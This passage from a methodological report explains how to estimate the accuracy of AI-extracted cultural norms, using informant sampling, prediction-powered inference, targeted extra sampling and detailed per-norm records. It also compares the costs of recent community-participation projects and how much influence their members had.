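A project also has to measure both rates for each community. Suppose the check also accepts 80% of a second community's norms, but its specificity there is .30. The true rate would be 48%, but a researcher who reused the Lucknow figures would report 72.5%. Such differences are likely, since the scores from Ochieng and colleagues' judges tracked Luo readers' scores closely but were about 40 points too high for the Xichangana stories. Yet *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a review of 33 papers, found that researchers tended to trust model judges too much across languages and usually relied on only one.

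Measuring each community's rate separately takes many informant hours. If the 200 hours had to cover ten communities, the random sample would include 40 accepted norms from each. If informants confirmed 33 of a community's 40, the interval for its rate would run from 68% to 91%.

Lee and colleagues point out that the correction may not be worth making if the aim is a single overall rate, because informants could use the same time to judge a plain random sample. They compared the two approaches on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. None of their seven model judges was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than human votes alone, although Claude Opus 4.6 was among those that came closer. On an easier benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. By their formula, a corrected estimate with the rates assumed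 for Lucknow would need about four times as many informant judgments as a plain random sample to be equally precise.

The correction is more useful for later batches. If the program extracts another 20,000 norms from a worse source, fewer of them will be right, but the check may still accept 91% of the right ones and reject 49% of the wrong ones. The project could then estimate the share of right norms in the new batch without new interviews. This works only if the check has the same error rates on both sources, and a change from film scripts to forum posts could easily alter them.

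### Prediction-powered inference

A more general method combines the model's verdicts on the whole list with informants' verdicts on a sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to do this for averages and many other statistics without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. For a share of right norms,

estimate = model's acceptance rate on the rest of the list + (informants' rate − model's rate, both on the sample)

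Suppose 600 norms are drawn at random from all 15,000. The model accepts 78% of this sample and 80% of the rest of the list, and informants confirm 71% of the sample. The estimate is 80 + (71 − 78) = 73%. It is slightly higher than 71% because the model accepted a smaller share of the sample than of the rest, which suggests that the sample happened to contain slightly more bad norms.

A model that is much too generous does not bias the result, because the term in brackets subtracts its average error. But as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025) explains, this requires the sample and the rest of the list to be drawn in the same way. If informants judged only the norms that interested them, the model's average error on those norms could differ from its average error on the rest.

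The original method can do worse than informants alone when the model's verdicts are poor. *PPI++* (2023) addresses this by adding a weight, λ, to the model's verdicts. In the version used by *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate is λ × 80 + (71 − λ × 78). This gives the original method's 73% when λ is 1 and the informants' 71% when λ is 0.

The software chooses λ from the data. For a check with a sensitivity of .91 and a specificity of .49, the original method would be no more precise than the informants' sample alone. With the best λ, about a half, the 600 judged norms would be as informative as roughly 740 judged norms without the check. The gain is modest but takes very little work, and a more accurate check would increase it. Neither method identifies which of the unjudged norms are wrong.

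### Extra sampling where models are weak

A random sample includes few norms on any one subject. If 1,500 of the 15,000 norms concern conversation at home, the sample of 600 will include only about 60. Models did badly on this sort of subject in the 90-society survey, and they often accept norms that belong to a neighbouring country. The 30 extra hours would let informants check another 200 norms from areas where models tend to make these errors.

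Those 200 norms must not distort the overall estimate. If all 200 were about conversation, that subject would make up a third of the norms the informants judged. It makes up only a tenth of the list, so it should count for a tenth of the estimate.

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, which describes an Indian evaluation project called Samiksha, recommends having model judges sort the material first and people check the most important or risky decisions. The project's results show why this can't replace a random sample. Scores from two models, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M, correlated at about .40 with each other but only about .13 with people's scores, so a low score from either model was a poor guide to which answers people disliked. Both models are old, but any model can give high marks to norms it misreads, and sorting by its scores would then keep informants from checking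 those norms.

### Finding what the list leaves out

Even a perfect review of 15,000 extracted norms would not show which norms are missing, so informants should list norms from memory before they see the extracted ones.

Writing norms from scratch is harder than checking them. In a pilot for *VideoNorms*, annotators who tried to write norms for video clips had so many to choose from that they often disagreed, and the work was slow and tiring. The researchers had annotators edit a model's norms instead, and acknowledge that their dataset therefore aims to be correct but does not cover every norm.

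Samiksha had more success with open-ended writing, though the task was to write health questions. Its 15 paid contributors also found this difficult at first, but with training and individual help they wrote 810 questions that people might ask a chatbot. The examples they were given influenced what they wrote, and after one about snakebite, several people asked about rat bites. An interviewer in Lucknow should therefore name a situation, such as a neighbour dropping in at dinner time, without giving a sample norm.

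The answers can also show roughly how much the list leaves out. If informants come up with 100 different norms and 30 are not on the list, the list is probably missing between 22% and 40% of the norms that come readily to mind. A program can find the closest entries for each norm, but an informant should decide whether any of them matches. A norm that only one person mentions is only a candidate, so other informants need to judge it too.

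### A record for each norm

A finished list usually states each norm in one sentence and doesn't show who agreed with it. A fuller record would keep what the informants said. This example record is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Norm | A host offers food again after a guest's first refusal |
| Original wording | In India, it is polite to always offer guests food and drink, even if they decline |
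| Source and model check | Film script; accepted |
| Confirmed by | Two of three informants: a woman in her sixties and a man in his forties, both from the old city |
| Holds for | Relatives and neighbours visiting a family home |
| Does not hold for | Guests who are fasting; people who come to do a job |
| Dissent | A woman in her twenties: among friends, one offer is enough |
| Approval | The woman in her sixties approves; the man finds it tiresome |
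| Permitted uses | Research and teaching |

Some projects already publish part of this. Liang and colleagues release the votes, the kind of norm and the group it affects. *VideoNorms* plans to release every annotator's version, which matters because the annotators often differed. All three gave the same answers for 54% of the American items but only 14% of the Chinese ones, and all three differed on 41% of the Chinese items. An item counted as agreed only if several fields matched, so these figures overstate disagreement about the norms themselves. Still, the benchmark includes only the 542 of 1,011 items with enough agreement, and a researcher studying differences within China would need the rest.

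Detailed records can identify informants. A neighbour might recognise "a widow of 61 who lives behind the mosque", so the published version should use broad descriptions, and informants should see it before it is released.

### What recent projects spent

Several recent projects have used both models and members of the communities concerned. None had to validate 20,000 norms, but they show some of what the work involves. Of these, *Amplify Initiative* (2025) had the most contributors from one region. It reports a pilot by Google Research, Makerere University in Uganda and researchers in Ghana, Kenya, Malawi and Nigeria, in which doctors, teachers, religious leaders and other experts wrote questions likely to draw harmful answers from a chatbot.

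| Project | People | Output | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samiksha, India | 5 civil-society organisations, 15 question writers and 23 raters (12 people did both) | 810 health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, with ratings of chatbots' answers | Organisations unpaid; 10 rupees per question, 20 per rating task |
| *Amplify Initiative*, five African countries | 155 experts, from 259 trained | 8,091 questions in seven languages | Payment or certificates, and credit as data authors |
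| Cahyawijaya and colleagues, Southeast Asia | Volunteers in and beyond the region | About 10,000 photographs in 85 days | Co-authorship for those who earned 200 points |
| *VideoNorms*, US and China | Three annotators per norm | 3,033 reviews of 1,011 norms | Pay above the local minimum wage |
| Ochieng and colleagues, five African communities | 19 representatives | 18,805 marked details in 199 stories | Internet allowance and gift vouchers |

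A Samiksha contributor who wrote 54 questions earned only 540 rupees, or about six US dollars. The Amplify team struggled to recruit experienced professionals, who were too busy, so it turned to younger ones, and the quality of the questions dropped slightly. Over 60% of the questions were in English.

Cahyawijaya and colleagues offer the clearest comparison of speed. At least 89% of the photographs people contributed were culturally relevant. Filtering pictures from existing web collections took four days, and about 85% of the pictures it kept were relevant. To set the filter, people judged 50 random pictures from each of five score bands, and the researchers kept the top two bands. This uses human time efficiently, but the score measured resemblance to pictures in earlier datasets, so the filter could easily have dropped customs missing from those datasets. They recommend filtering for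 large training sets and contributions from people for difficult tests.

*VideoNorms* provides the best evidence of what community members change in a model's output. Annotators edited 18% to 26% of the fields that Gemini 2.0 Pro had filled in for American shows, and 42% to 53% for Chinese ones. The fields included details such as when an event began and ended, so these percentages are not error rates for norms. But if informants in Lucknow edited half of what they saw, a form with only "yes" and "no" would not record their corrections.

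### Are members only doing quality control?

One objection to all such schemes is that outsiders choose the questions and categories, and community members only check the results. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* makes this criticism of ordinary crowdsourcing, in which a company sets the terms and decides which answers are acceptable.

For example, the students in Dey and colleagues' study judged whether norms were representative of their countries, then had to assign each one to a cultural dimension devised by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede. They then rated its intensity as low, medium or high according to their country's published score on that dimension. A student who thought the dimension did not explain a norm had little opportunity to say so. Consultation can be just as limited. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) describes six datasets developed "with reference to native speaker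 consultation", which could mean that speakers chose what to test or only that they corrected the wording.

Samiksha involved community organisations earlier. Interviews with the five organisations determined the health topics and informed the criteria for a good answer. The researchers kept sensitive subjects such as reproductive health because the organisations said women might find it easier to ask a chatbot than a relative about them. The organisations also wanted answers to take account of a person's family and social situation, but the final criteria were clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, which aren't specific to any community. Researchers can therefore ask a community for its categories and still lose them when summarising its answers.

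Members had more influence over the headings in Pujari and Goldwasser's study. The annotators, who had grown up in China, named each heading and described its setting, the people it binds and what would violate it, but GPT-3.5 had written the descriptions they were sorting. Ochieng and colleagues started from members' own explanations in the group discussions and built a list of eight ways stories go wrong, including omission and the wrong form of address, though the researchers did the final sorting themselves. Qadri and colleagues worked with local research partners on how to phrase the questions for their workshops on pictures and whom to invite.

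Small tasks can suit informants with little time. The organisations involved in Samiksha were willing to help but could spare only a few hour-long sessions, and they could not have written or scored hundreds of answers. Many informants may also prefer paid checking to unpaid meetings about categories. The unfairness lies partly in offering them only checking work and in not paying them for the meetings.

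In the Lucknow plan, the first 40 hours are for this purpose. Informants might decide that "politeness" is a poor heading because it mixes a host's duties to a guest with a daughter-in-law's duties to her elders. A program could then re-sort the list under the informants' headings. People in Karachi might choose different headings, which would make the two lists harder to compare. The project could keep the researchers' categories as a second set of labels, so that the lists can still be compared without changing the informants' headings.
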